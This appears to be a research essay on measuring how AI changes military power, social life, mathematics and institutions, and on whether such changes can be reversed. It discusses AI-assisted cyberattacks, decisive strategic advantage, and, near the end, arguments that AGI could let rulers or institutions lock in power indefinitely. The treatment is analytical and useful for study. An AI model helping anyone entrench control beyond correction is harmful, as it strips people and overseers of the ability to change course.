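Many of these attacks have a military or strategic purpose. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three-quarters had links to states. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* describes a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and EU members attributed to Russia's security service. If it had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost power. Hours of lost electricity, or days an air base cannot operate, would measure military effect better than the number of incidents.

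AI's technical ability has risen much faster than any of these counts. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports that British ministers, citing tests by the government's AI Security Institute, wrote in April 2026 that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling about every four months, compared with every eight months earlier. Over a full year, the newer rate would raise capability eightfold and the earlier rate less than threefold. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC had judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government had used AI agents to attack about 30 organisations with limited human involvement, according to ICAEW, the accountants' institute. The campaign came close to contradicting the NCSC's forecast, but people still directed it. By December 2026,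 the NCSC had published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

The same ability helps defenders. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in a programming language used by 70% of the world's websites. The Record quotes the NCSC on a risk of "advantage shifting towards the attacker", but reports that the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, expected AI to transform both offence and defence within months. Analysts could track the balance between attackers and defenders by measuring the share of serious flaws that attackers exploit before most users have installed a fix. If AI speeds up both sides equally, this share will stay roughly constant however many flaws AI finds.

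### Why electricity took decades to change armed forces

Ding and Dafoe argue that AI is probably a general purpose technology like electricity, and that most writing on military AI wrongly compares it to narrow technologies such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. General purpose technologies change military power through many small improvements and through the productivity of the whole economy, and they do so only after a long delay. Ding and Dafoe call this a general-purpose military transformation.

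Electricity is their main case. It gave armed forces searchlights, telegraphs, telephones, radio, centrally controlled guns and eventually radar. It also changed how factories were powered. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power installed in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% by 1919, which helped to make mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. American factories produced more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War. A list of electrical weapons would leave out electricity's contribution to this output.

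To measure the delay, Ding and Dafoe record when a military application first appeared, when it was first used in war, and when it became common.

| Application | Introduced | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffectively | 1938 |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s | 1914–18 | 1914 |
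| Electrically powered army guns | 1950s | 1960s | 1960s |

Naval guns took about forty years to go from introduction to wide adoption, and half the British battlefleet had central electric firing before a major war tested it. An analyst using only combat records would have noticed this change very late. Adoption was slow for human as well as technical reasons. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because captains saw orders from shore as a threat to their authority.

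Experts were also poor judges of which applications would matter. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions who championed electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Others expected electric rays that would kill whole armies. In the 1930s, rumours of a German death ray led Britain's Air Ministry to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt, who thought a ray unlikely and was working on detecting objects by radio instead. Analysts who had watched for electrical super-weapons would have missed radar, which received the largest share of the American wartime research office's budget.

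Ding and Dafoe also argue that countries with a strong civilian industry in a technology gain the most from it. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904. But at the Battle of Tannenberg ten years later, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and sent orders that the Germans could read. About 100,000 of that army's men were captured. Russia's submarines, by contrast, were close to Britain's in quality, which suggests that general backwardness does not fully explain the army's poor communications. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the submarines depended on German engines.

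Horowitz considers the opposite possibility, that commercial AI will spread quickly to many armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as adoption, because an armed force can buy a model quickly but needs longer to reorganise supply, training and command around it. To test Ding and Dafoe's theory, an analyst would measure how many branches of an armed force rely on AI, how many ordinary engineers it can recruit, and how much of its equipment budget goes on AI. For comparison, electrical installations made up 30% of the cost of a British warship by 1960.

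### Whether an advantage could arrive suddenly

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Others fear much faster change. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one group dominate the world. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, writing for RAND in 2025, listed the sudden appearance of a decisive weapon among the main security problems that very advanced AI could create. One of their examples is a first cyberattack so complete that the victim could not respond in kind. They listed slower shifts in national power as a separate problem.

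Ding and Dafoe warn against inferring rapid military adoption from rapid technical progress, and the history of radio supports them. But a shortage of skilled people slowed electrification, and electricity could not train electricians or redesign factories. If AI can do engineering work, it could relieve a similar shortage, and the delay before military adoption could be much shorter. Ding and Dafoe accept that adoption may be speeding up in general, that autonomy makes AI different from electricity, and that a single historical case can support only limited conclusions.

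AI will probably also change some military activities faster than others. Attackers took up AI agents for hacking within months, because software is easy to copy and doesn't require new equipment such as ships. Rebuilding an army's logistics would take years even with excellent software. A sudden advantage is therefore most plausible where AI can use equipment that already exists, such as computer networks, satellites and sensors.

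Even a slow military transformation can lead to a sudden defeat before it is complete. Armies were decades away from full electrification in 1914, yet poor communications contributed to a disastrous defeat at Tannenberg that year. We therefore cannot use a date for the complete transformation, such as the 2050s, to predict when a gap between two countries will first become dangerous.

### Losing confidence in nuclear retaliation

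The most serious threshold concerns nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack if its enemies believe enough of its weapons would survive for it to retaliate. AI might weaken that belief by analysing sensor data to find submarines and mobile launchers, guiding missile defences, or disrupting the systems that carry orders.

Finding most of the weapons is not enough. Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

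| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Less than 1 in 25,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

If launchers fail independently, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers would still face an 87% chance of some retaliation. This is a strong reason to doubt that gradual improvements in tracking would make a first strike attractive. But if all 200 need orders from one network, and the attacker has a 50% chance of disabling it, the chance of no retaliation is at least 50% even if every launcher survives. Analysts should therefore look for shared points of failure as well as count weapons. Missile defences could also stop some of the missiles fired by surviving launchers.

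Deterrence depends on beliefs, so it could fail before anyone was able to disarm a rival. A government that feared for its arsenal might build more warheads, keep more submarines at sea, prepare to launch on the first warning of an attack, or let local commanders fire without orders. These are possible indicators, but they have other causes. By Pentagon estimates, China's warhead stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 by 2024. Fear of AI might have contributed, but so might American missile defences or a wish for higher status. A usable threshold might require a nuclear power to make at least two such changes within five years and to give AI as a reason, publicly or in documents disclosed later, though this would miss a government that was afraid but did nothing.

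Secrecy makes the threshold especially hard to observe. A state that could track its rival's submarines would want to hide this, because the rival would change its routes or equipment if it found out. During the First World War, British codebreakers could track German U-boats through their radio messages. Ding and Dafoe quote one assessment that this did more than anything else to defeat the U-boats. The advantage lasted only while the Germans kept transmitting. States may also exaggerate what their AI can do, since a rival that believes the claim may give way without a fight.

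A major war would show which side is stronger, but major wars are rare. If they began at random, once every 25 years on average, no major war would begin in about two-thirds of decades. A decisive advantage could emerge and disappear within such a decade without showing up in records of losses or territory. War games and exercises can provide some of the missing evidence, but their organisers have to assume how well the new weapons work, which is usually what outsiders most want to know.

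## Measuring change in daily life, relationships and knowledge

The social dimension is the hardest of the four to measure, even though researchers can simply ask people about their friendships and happiness. Its statistical series are short. The polling company Gallup, for example, began tracking loneliness worldwide only in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. Words also change meaning as behaviour changes. A teenager who says in 2026 that a friend gave her advice may mean a chatbot, which nobody would have meant in 2016. People also describe their lives relative to what they have got used to.

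It helps to separate what people do, how they feel, and which concepts and norms they use, because any of these can change while the others stay the same. If a widower starts talking to an AI system for an hour every evening, his behaviour has changed, but he may or may not feel less lonely, and his neighbours may come to see the arrangement as a friendship or think it shameful.

### Where the hours go

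Time-use surveys give the most concrete evidence about behaviour. In the American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003, people account for the whole of the previous day, activity by activity, and say who was with them. Every day has 24 hours, so time for a new activity has to come from an old one, and the diaries can show which. To measure the total change, let b₁ be the average minutes a day that people spent on the first activity at the baseline, and t₁ the average now:

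D = ½ × (|t₁ − b₁| + |t₂ − b₂| + … + |tₙ − bₙ|)

The sum is halved because it counts each minute moved between activities twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. If paid work falls by 120 minutes a day while television rises by 70 and looking after family by 50, D is 120 minutes, or about 8% of the day.

The result depends on the categories. If people replace an evening with friends by an evening with an AI companion, and coders file both under socialising, D is zero. Diaries also focus on the main activity, so they may miss someone chatting with an AI while watching television. Averages can also hide intense use. If 5% of people spend four hours a day with an AI companion, they add only 12 minutes a day to the national average.

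### AI companions and loneliness

Most surveys of AI companionship ask whether people have used it at all, which is a weaker measure than hours of use. The largest recent survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. However, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), participants in 14 of the 16 countries were not randomly selected, and people who answer online surveys may use AI more than others do.

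Definitions matter even more. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adult internet users had used a language model for at least one of several companionship purposes in the past six months. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, though only about half of those were regular users. The surveys also cover different ages and countries, so putting the three figures in date order would wrongly suggest that AI companionship fell from 80% to 33% in under a year.

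Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness than non-users, after adjustment for other factors. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 25% of non-users were very lonely, 70% higher odds would mean that about 36% of users were.

Lonely people may be more likely to try AI companions, so this link doesn't show that the companions make people lonely. Suppose 42% of lonely young people and 30% of the rest try one, and it has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The odds of being lonely will still be about 70% higher among users than non-users. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether loneliness leads people to use AI, AI use makes them lonely, or some other circumstance leads to both.

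Following the same people over time can show whether AI companionship or loneliness came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the study linked AI companionship to more loneliness. The researchers also recorded major life events, which matters because a divorce might lead someone to a chatbot first and make them lonelier later. But they cannot have recorded everything that affects both chatbot use and loneliness, and only an experiment that assigned companions at random could remove the problem.

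National totals are even harder to interpret. YouGov (2026) found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while people began to use chatbots in more personal ways. But only 15% of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with one. Chatbots could explain the whole 10-point fall only if two-thirds of that group had stopped being lonely because of them, which is hard to believe.

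A stronger sign of extreme change would be a fall in the share of young people with a close friend they see in person. That share is still about 93% in the typical country, according to Pplware, and only 4% of young people have digital friendships but no in-person ones. AI companionship is common, but so far there is little sign that it has replaced human friendship.

### Life satisfaction when expectations move

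A standard question about life satisfaction asks people to imagine a ladder on which step 10 is the best possible life for them and step 0 the worst, and to say where they stand. But people's idea of the best possible life can change. Suppose someone's life is worth 70 on an absolute scale that nobody can observe, and the best life they can imagine is worth 100. They answer 7. AI then raises their life to 84, but they also see people living in ways they had never thought possible, and the best life they can imagine rises to 120. They still answer 7. If answers stay the same over time, it may therefore be because nothing has changed, or because lives have improved and expectations have risen with them.

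Researchers can test for this by asking people to rate their own lives and a few short descriptions of other people's lives, much as V-Dem asks its experts to rate imaginary countries. In the example, a described life worth 70 would score 7 at first and 5.8 later, which would show that people's standards had risen. The method works only if people keep reading the description the same way, but a life without AI help might sound ordinary in 2026 and like poverty in 2046.

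Answers to questions about the previous day's feelings depend less on comparison, but each group needs its own baseline. Gallup found that 25% of young men in the United States reported loneliness, compared with 17% of other American adults and 4% of young men in Slovakia. A world average could hide a large change among young Americans.

Different expectations also affect comparisons between people and machines. Gallup's researchers warn against directly comparing how young people rate AI companions and friends, because young people may expect less of a chatbot. Of those with an AI companion, 45% in Australia and 12% in Poland rated the relationship highly. This gap may come from different standards or habits of answering surveys, even if the companions are much the same in both countries.

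Changes in trust are also hard to interpret because trust can be justified or mistaken. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Only a faster fall would suggest an effect from AI, and even that could be a sensible response. If AI makes it easy to fake a relative's voice, people who stop trusting phone calls are protecting themselves. Analysts should therefore measure trustworthiness too, for example by asking people whether strangers would return a lost wallet, then leaving wallets in the street and counting how many are returned.

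### How to observe a change in concepts

Effects on basic beliefs and values, which Hopster calls "depth", have no natural unit of measurement, but researchers can look for signs of them in words, judgments and rules.

Word counts are good at showing when a word spread, as in Hopster's account of "disruption". A 16th-century surgeon used "disrupted" to describe wounds. Google's counts of words in books show "disruption" and related words becoming common only in the decades after the Second World War, and "disruptive technology" was very rare before the 1990s. The counts don't show what the word meant, though, and technology companies later came to use it as praise.

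Judgments about fixed cases come closer to measuring meaning. Researchers could describe the widower and his AI system in the same words every year and ask whether the two are friends. If a share p of people say yes, the chance that two people picked at random disagree is 2p(1 − p). That is 4% when p is 2%, 50% when p is 50%, and about 10% when p is 95%. High disagreement indicates that a norm is unsettled, which is close to what Hopster means by disruption. Low disagreement at a new level of p suggests that a transformation is complete. Researchers would need to report p along with the level of disagreement, because disagreement is low both before and after the change.

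Laws, professional codes and editorial policies are dated and public, so they are the easiest traces of change to collect. But they tend to come after the change itself, and people may ignore them.

### What forecasters expect for relationships and thinking

Forecasts can show which social changes informed people think likely, but they don't measure change that has already happened. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public how AI would affect American life over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their answers.

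| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | – | 36.9% |
| AI's overall impact will be somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

39% of the public expected people to get worse at making difficult decisions, slightly more than expected them to improve. The percentages show how many respondents expected a change but not how large a change they expected, so the 68.4% who expected a loss of social skill could have expected a slight loss or a severe one.

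If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them expect AI to damage relationships but be good overall (57.5% + 68.4% − 100% = 25.9%). A single rating of AI's impact would not show this.

It would also be hard to check these forecasts in 2046, because "better at solving problems" could refer to people working with AI or without it. Pocket calculators, for example, made people faster at arithmetic but probably worse at mental arithmetic. The public and the experts may disagree about the future, or they may have understood the question differently. Testing people on a fixed set of problems, both with and without AI, would show which forecast was right.

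### Research mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good institution to examine in full because it is small, has excellent records and changed a great deal within a year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results than of earlier human ones, so the surge does not come from AI merely disproving false conjectures.

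The scaled change used for the Industrial Revolution also works here. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years means that some years had none, so the earlier range was 0 to 4 a year. Even if the other half of the year brought no more solutions, the scaled change would be (32 − 4) / (4 − 0) = 7. World life expectancy had almost the same score, 7.2, although it describes how long everybody lives rather than progress on a list of 100 problems, so the ratio measures how extreme a change is but not how broad it is.

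The count will also stop being useful soon. At the same pace, the remaining 68 problems would last about 13 months, after which new solutions would drop to zero while AI kept improving. Other counts have other faults. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 that 111 entries on a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years before. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company had tried about 4,000 and released no data on which ones its model failed to solve. Without that data, outsiders can't tell whether a later model with a higher success rate is better or was given easier problems.

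The number of solved problems is no longer a fair measure of understanding, because a proof can now be written without anyone understanding it. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* describes 17 million lines of computer-checked code and an attempt at a readable version that ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody can yet explain why the theorem is true. In a related case, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the checked code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, does not match the argument in the accompanying paper.

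Twenty-five leading mathematicians raised this objection in a letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. This looks like a deep change in Hopster's sense, because "proved" and "understood" used to go together, and mathematicians now need to measure them separately. One possible measure of understanding is how many specialists who did not work on a proof can explain its main idea to colleagues a year later.

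The share of papers that disclose AI use gives a better idea of how widely mathematicians use it. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 papers in two fields that were posted to an online archive during one week in September.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with other things, such as language or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
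| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |

The true share is between 35%, if none of the silent authors used AI for their mathematics, and 91%, if all of them did. The two fields had nearly the same disclosure rate, which suggests that use was not confined to one speciality. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. This doesn't show that use has grown since September, because the samples differ and authors may have become more open. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require disclosure statements with all new submissions by the end of the year, which could raise disclosure sharply without any change in how people work.

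The evidence on careers is weaker than the main survey figure suggests. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Only 9% said it had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*.

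These answers show the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose all 266 had started with a 50% chance of staying, so that 133 would be expected to stay. If that chance fell to 45% for the 186 or so pessimists, the expected number would fall only to about 124. If it fell to 10% for them, the expected number would fall to about 59. Either outcome would be consistent with the survey. Leaving was also common before AI. Technology Networks' *Almost 50% of Scientists Are Leaving Academia Within 10 Years* describes a study of 142,776 scientists who began publishing in 2000, almost half of whom had stopped within a decade.

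Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through email lists and word of mouth, which may have attracted the most worried people. Opinion was also changing quickly. In July, many of the mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* were optimistic about their own work. Almost all the survey answers arrived between mid-September and 6 October, when OpenAI released its hundreds of results.

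Norms about authorship are the most visibly unsettled. The Leiden Declaration, which a group of 16 researchers drafted and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The choice matters because authors also take responsibility for errors. Old norms about credit still have force, though. Mint reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit a collaborator who works for Anthropic.

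Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving a paper credit only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, even if a person did the rest by hand. This may be a sensible way to judge a paper in a given year, but it would be a poor indicator over time. The same proof would earn less credit in 2027 than in 2026 because the tools had improved, so human contributions would seem to shrink even if mathematicians did the same work as before. Anyone who used it to track change would need to judge every paper against the tools available on one fixed date.

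| Evidence | Extreme? | Broad? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major problems solved | Yes, eight times the record for a full year in only six months | Across mathematics, but within one profession | The theorems will stay proved, but the pace cannot continue on a fixed list |
| Papers disclosing AI | Probably, but there is no comparable earlier count | Similar in the two fields that De Bie checked | Unclear while disclosure rules are changing |
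| Survey on careers | Unclear, because it records direction only | Many institutions, but a self-selected group | Unknown until people leave or stay |
| Dispute over authorship | Potentially, since it concerns what an author is | Other creative professions face similar questions | Not settled |

The evidence supports a finding of extreme change in what mathematicians can prove, but not yet in mathematics as an institution, because its jobs, training and rules for assigning credit have only begun to change in response.

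### Baseline data to collect now

Anyone judging the change later will need records from before it was complete, because people who have adapted to it won't reliably remember what life was like before. Several kinds of data that would be easy to collect in 2026 will be impossible to recreate in 2036.

- Time diaries should record AI use separately, including use alongside another activity. Agencies should keep people's own descriptions of their day so that later researchers can sort them into new categories.
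- Surveys of companionship, life satisfaction and trust should follow the same people for years, including those who don't use AI. They should include fixed descriptions of lives and relationships for everyone to rate. When a question has to change, half the sample should get the old wording for at least a year.
- Tests of writing, problem-solving and decision-making should measure people with and without AI, using problems that the organisers keep secret.
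- Mathematicians should freeze a long list of open problems, and AI companies should report every attempt on it, including failures.
- Journals should require disclosure in a standard form. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues for detailed, compulsory statements to protect the field's integrity, and the same statements would give analysts a consistent series.
- Universities should record where each year's new doctoral graduates in mathematics are working one, five and ten years later, and compare them with those who graduated before 2026.

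Some of the mathematical baseline can still be recovered from old papers. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that researchers have stopped ending papers with open conjectures, for fear that bots will collect them, and that others publish early so that AI does not beat them to a result. Anyone can compare the number of conjectures at the end of papers from 2015 and 2026, but it is too late to survey mathematicians in 2015 on whether they would call a machine a colleague.

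## Judging whether a change will last

An analyst has to estimate whether a change will last from what people would need to do to undo it. Nobody can observe in 2026 whether mathematicians will still list machines as authors in 2056, or whether firms will still use AI to run their accounts.

### What it would take to undo a change

Reversibility comes in degrees. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, ranks them from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility as the limit. The degree depends on how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke the change, and whether anything can substitute for what people lost. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adapt these factors, counting a change as irreversible if its effects last a long time, nobody can undo it except at enormous cost, and nothing can substitute for what it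 created, damaged or destroyed.

The condition that effects be long-lasting doesn't help with forecasting, because duration is what the analyst is trying to predict. However, the analyst can examine costs and substitutes now. The same is true of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's practical test, which is whether any motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse the change. They apply it only to changes that have already happened. An analyst could carry it out in four steps.

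1. Name the feature that changed, and the date by which it had clearly changed.
2. Find the group with the most reason to undo it.
3. Estimate what undoing it would cost that group, and check whether enough people still know the old way of doing things.
4. Look for anything else that does the same job.

Whether a change counts as practically irreversible depends on when it is judged. Electricity easily qualifies today, since nothing else does the same job. In 1899, when electric motors were still rare in American factories, manufacturers could have gone back to steam at a modest cost. For this reason, Verbruggen treats the cost of revoking a change as dependent on time.

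Whether the changes brought by nuclear weapons are reversible depends on which feature is measured. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in recent years, and South Africa dismantled all six of its bombs around 1990. The number of weapons is therefore reversible, but the ability to build them is not, because nobody can erase the knowledge. *Approaching irreversibility in global nuclear politics* describes how people who work on disarmament have run into the same ambiguity, using "irreversibility" in different and sometimes conflicting ways.

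People gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), even though by the 1980s manufacturers all over the world used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. After scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. How widely people used CFCs was a poor guide to whether they would last, because other chemicals could do the same jobs, such as keeping food cold. The damage is lasting longer than the practice that caused it, since scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully until the 2060s.

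Whether one thing can substitute for another sometimes depends on people's values. Verbruggen notes that it depends on the weight people give to a thing's identity relative to its function. If AI tutors replaced human teachers and pupils learned just as much, a parent who cared only about exam results would say that nothing was lost, but a parent who wanted her son to be taught by a person would disagree. Test scores could not resolve that disagreement.

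### Dependence, coordination and enforcement

Changes that pass the practical test can last for quite different reasons, and each reason leaves different evidence.

| Why the change lasts | Example | Evidence to look for | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People depend on it | Electricity in hospitals | Serious harm when the supply fails | A good substitute |
| Nobody can coordinate to undo it | Nuclear arsenals | Parties who would give it up only if the others did | A treaty, or an authority that moves everyone at once |
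| Someone enforces it | Censorship | People break the rule whenever enforcement lapses | The enforcer loses power or has a change of mind |

Failures of coordination can look permanent and then disappear quickly. In 1966, no Swedish driver could safely have switched to driving on the right on their own, but on 3 September 1967 the government moved the whole country over from the left.

Service failures offer an easy way to measure dependence on AI. If an AI system goes down for a day and a company still processes 90% of its usual invoices, the company doesn't depend on it much. Short failures can make dependence look lower than it is, because staff may postpone difficult work, or higher, because staff may struggle at first with tasks they would soon relearn. Anthropic's withdrawal of its two newest models for almost three weeks in June 2026 lasted long enough to be informative, but customers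 could switch to other models, so it tested their dependence on those two products rather than on AI in general.

The reason a change lasts can also shift over time. A government might force its ministries to use an AI system, and ten years later the ministries might have nobody left who could do the work without it. They would then keep using the system even if the government stopped requiring it. Analysts should therefore repeat the test every few years and record how many people can still do the work unaided.

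### What the QWERTY keyboard shows about lock-in

Path dependence means that early events still shape an outcome long after the reasons for them have gone. Lock-in is the extreme case. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists disagree about what it shows.

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard to give the classic account of how an early lead becomes permanent. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. Each new user made the layout more attractive to the next, and retraining was expensive, so QWERTY kept its lead. David thought the market had settled on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout worked so much faster that their retraining paid for itself within ten days.

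The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. Dvorak had been the navy's leading expert on studies of this kind. In a government trial in 1956, ten typists trained for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to type as fast on the new layout as they had on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than colleagues who received extra training on QWERTY.

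In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis separated three situations that writers often call path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option and could have taken it, but did not. Only the third involves an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that convincing examples of it were rare.

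A rough calculation suggests why QWERTY's survival alone isn't enough to choose between the two accounts. Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours and makes a person 5% faster. Someone who types for 500 hours a year would save about 24 hours a year, so they would need more than four years to recover the time. Many people would not bother, even if every keyboard let them choose. Most computers now let users change the layout in their settings, but hardly anyone does. Coordination between offices and typists can no longer be the main obstacle, so habit or the small benefit of switching probably explains most of QWERTY's continued use.

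Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid the dispute by using the term "lock-in" without claiming anything about the quality of the path. That is sensible for measurement, but an analyst still has to find out whether anybody wants to leave. If firms are still using AI for their accounts in 2040, it may be because they can't go back or because they are happy with it. A sharp price rise would help show which, because satisfied customers with alternatives would leave while locked-in customers would keep paying.

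### The arithmetic of reversal

Duration also has a simple mathematical form. Let h be the chance that a change is undone in any given year, and assume for now that it stays constant. The chance that the change survives for t years is (1 − h)^t, and its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having ended, is

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − h)

| Yearly chance of reversal | Half-life in years | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
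|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | About 69 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | About 690 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 | 99.8% | 99% |

A change with a 1% chance of reversal each year will probably end within a human lifetime, while one with a 0.1% chance could outlast most states. A short record is barely enough to distinguish the two. Suppose an analyst initially considers both rates equally likely for the widespread use of generative AI, which began about four years ago. Four years without a reversal raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to only about 51%. Raising it to 95% would take roughly 325 years without a reversal.

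Comparing many similar changes gives faster results. If 100 countries adopted the same kind of AI policy and each had a 1% yearly chance of dropping it, about 18 would have dropped it after 20 years. At 0.1%, only about two would have. This method needs cases that are truly similar and largely independent, and a complete list of them, including the failures. A list drawn from history books would mostly contain changes that lasted long enough for historians to notice them.

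The yearly chance that a change will be reversed probably varies over time. It may start high, while opponents are still organised and people remember the old arrangement, and fall as a new generation grows up without that arrangement. It may rise when a founder dies or a better technology appears. The average rate across a group of changes can fall even if no individual change becomes more secure, because the fragile ones tend to be reversed sooner. If half the changes in a group have a 10% yearly chance of reversal and half have a 0.1% chance, the average begins at about 5%. Among the changes still in place after 50 years, it is about 0.15%.

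Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how deliberate effort could lower the chance that a change is reversed, a process it calls "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might at first secure their power for only ten years. They could use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure another 40, and so on.

If every stage has a 95% chance of success, the leaders have about a 60% chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. A constant yearly risk with the same 95% chance of surviving the first decade would give a half-life of about 135 years. But even with lengthening stages, the leaders would eventually fail if the 5% risk remained at every stage. To last indefinitely, they would need each stage to be safer than the one before as well as longer. An observer could look for early signs of this, such as a ruler who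 uses emergency powers to postpone an election and then uses the extra time to replace the judges who might object.

### Whether AI could preserve an institution for millennia

Past rulers often wanted their laws and values to last forever. They failed because they died, their successors wanted different things, and rebellions, invasions or new technology disrupted their plans. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the tasks an institution needs to survive, could remove most of these causes of change. They think institutions could then pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

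One argument that AI could make societal change last is that it could preserve what an institution's founders intended. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new case, whereas an AI system that understood the drafters' aims could answer directly. Digital error correction could keep copies of that system exact for as long as anyone maintained the hardware, and storing copies in many places would protect the system from local disasters.

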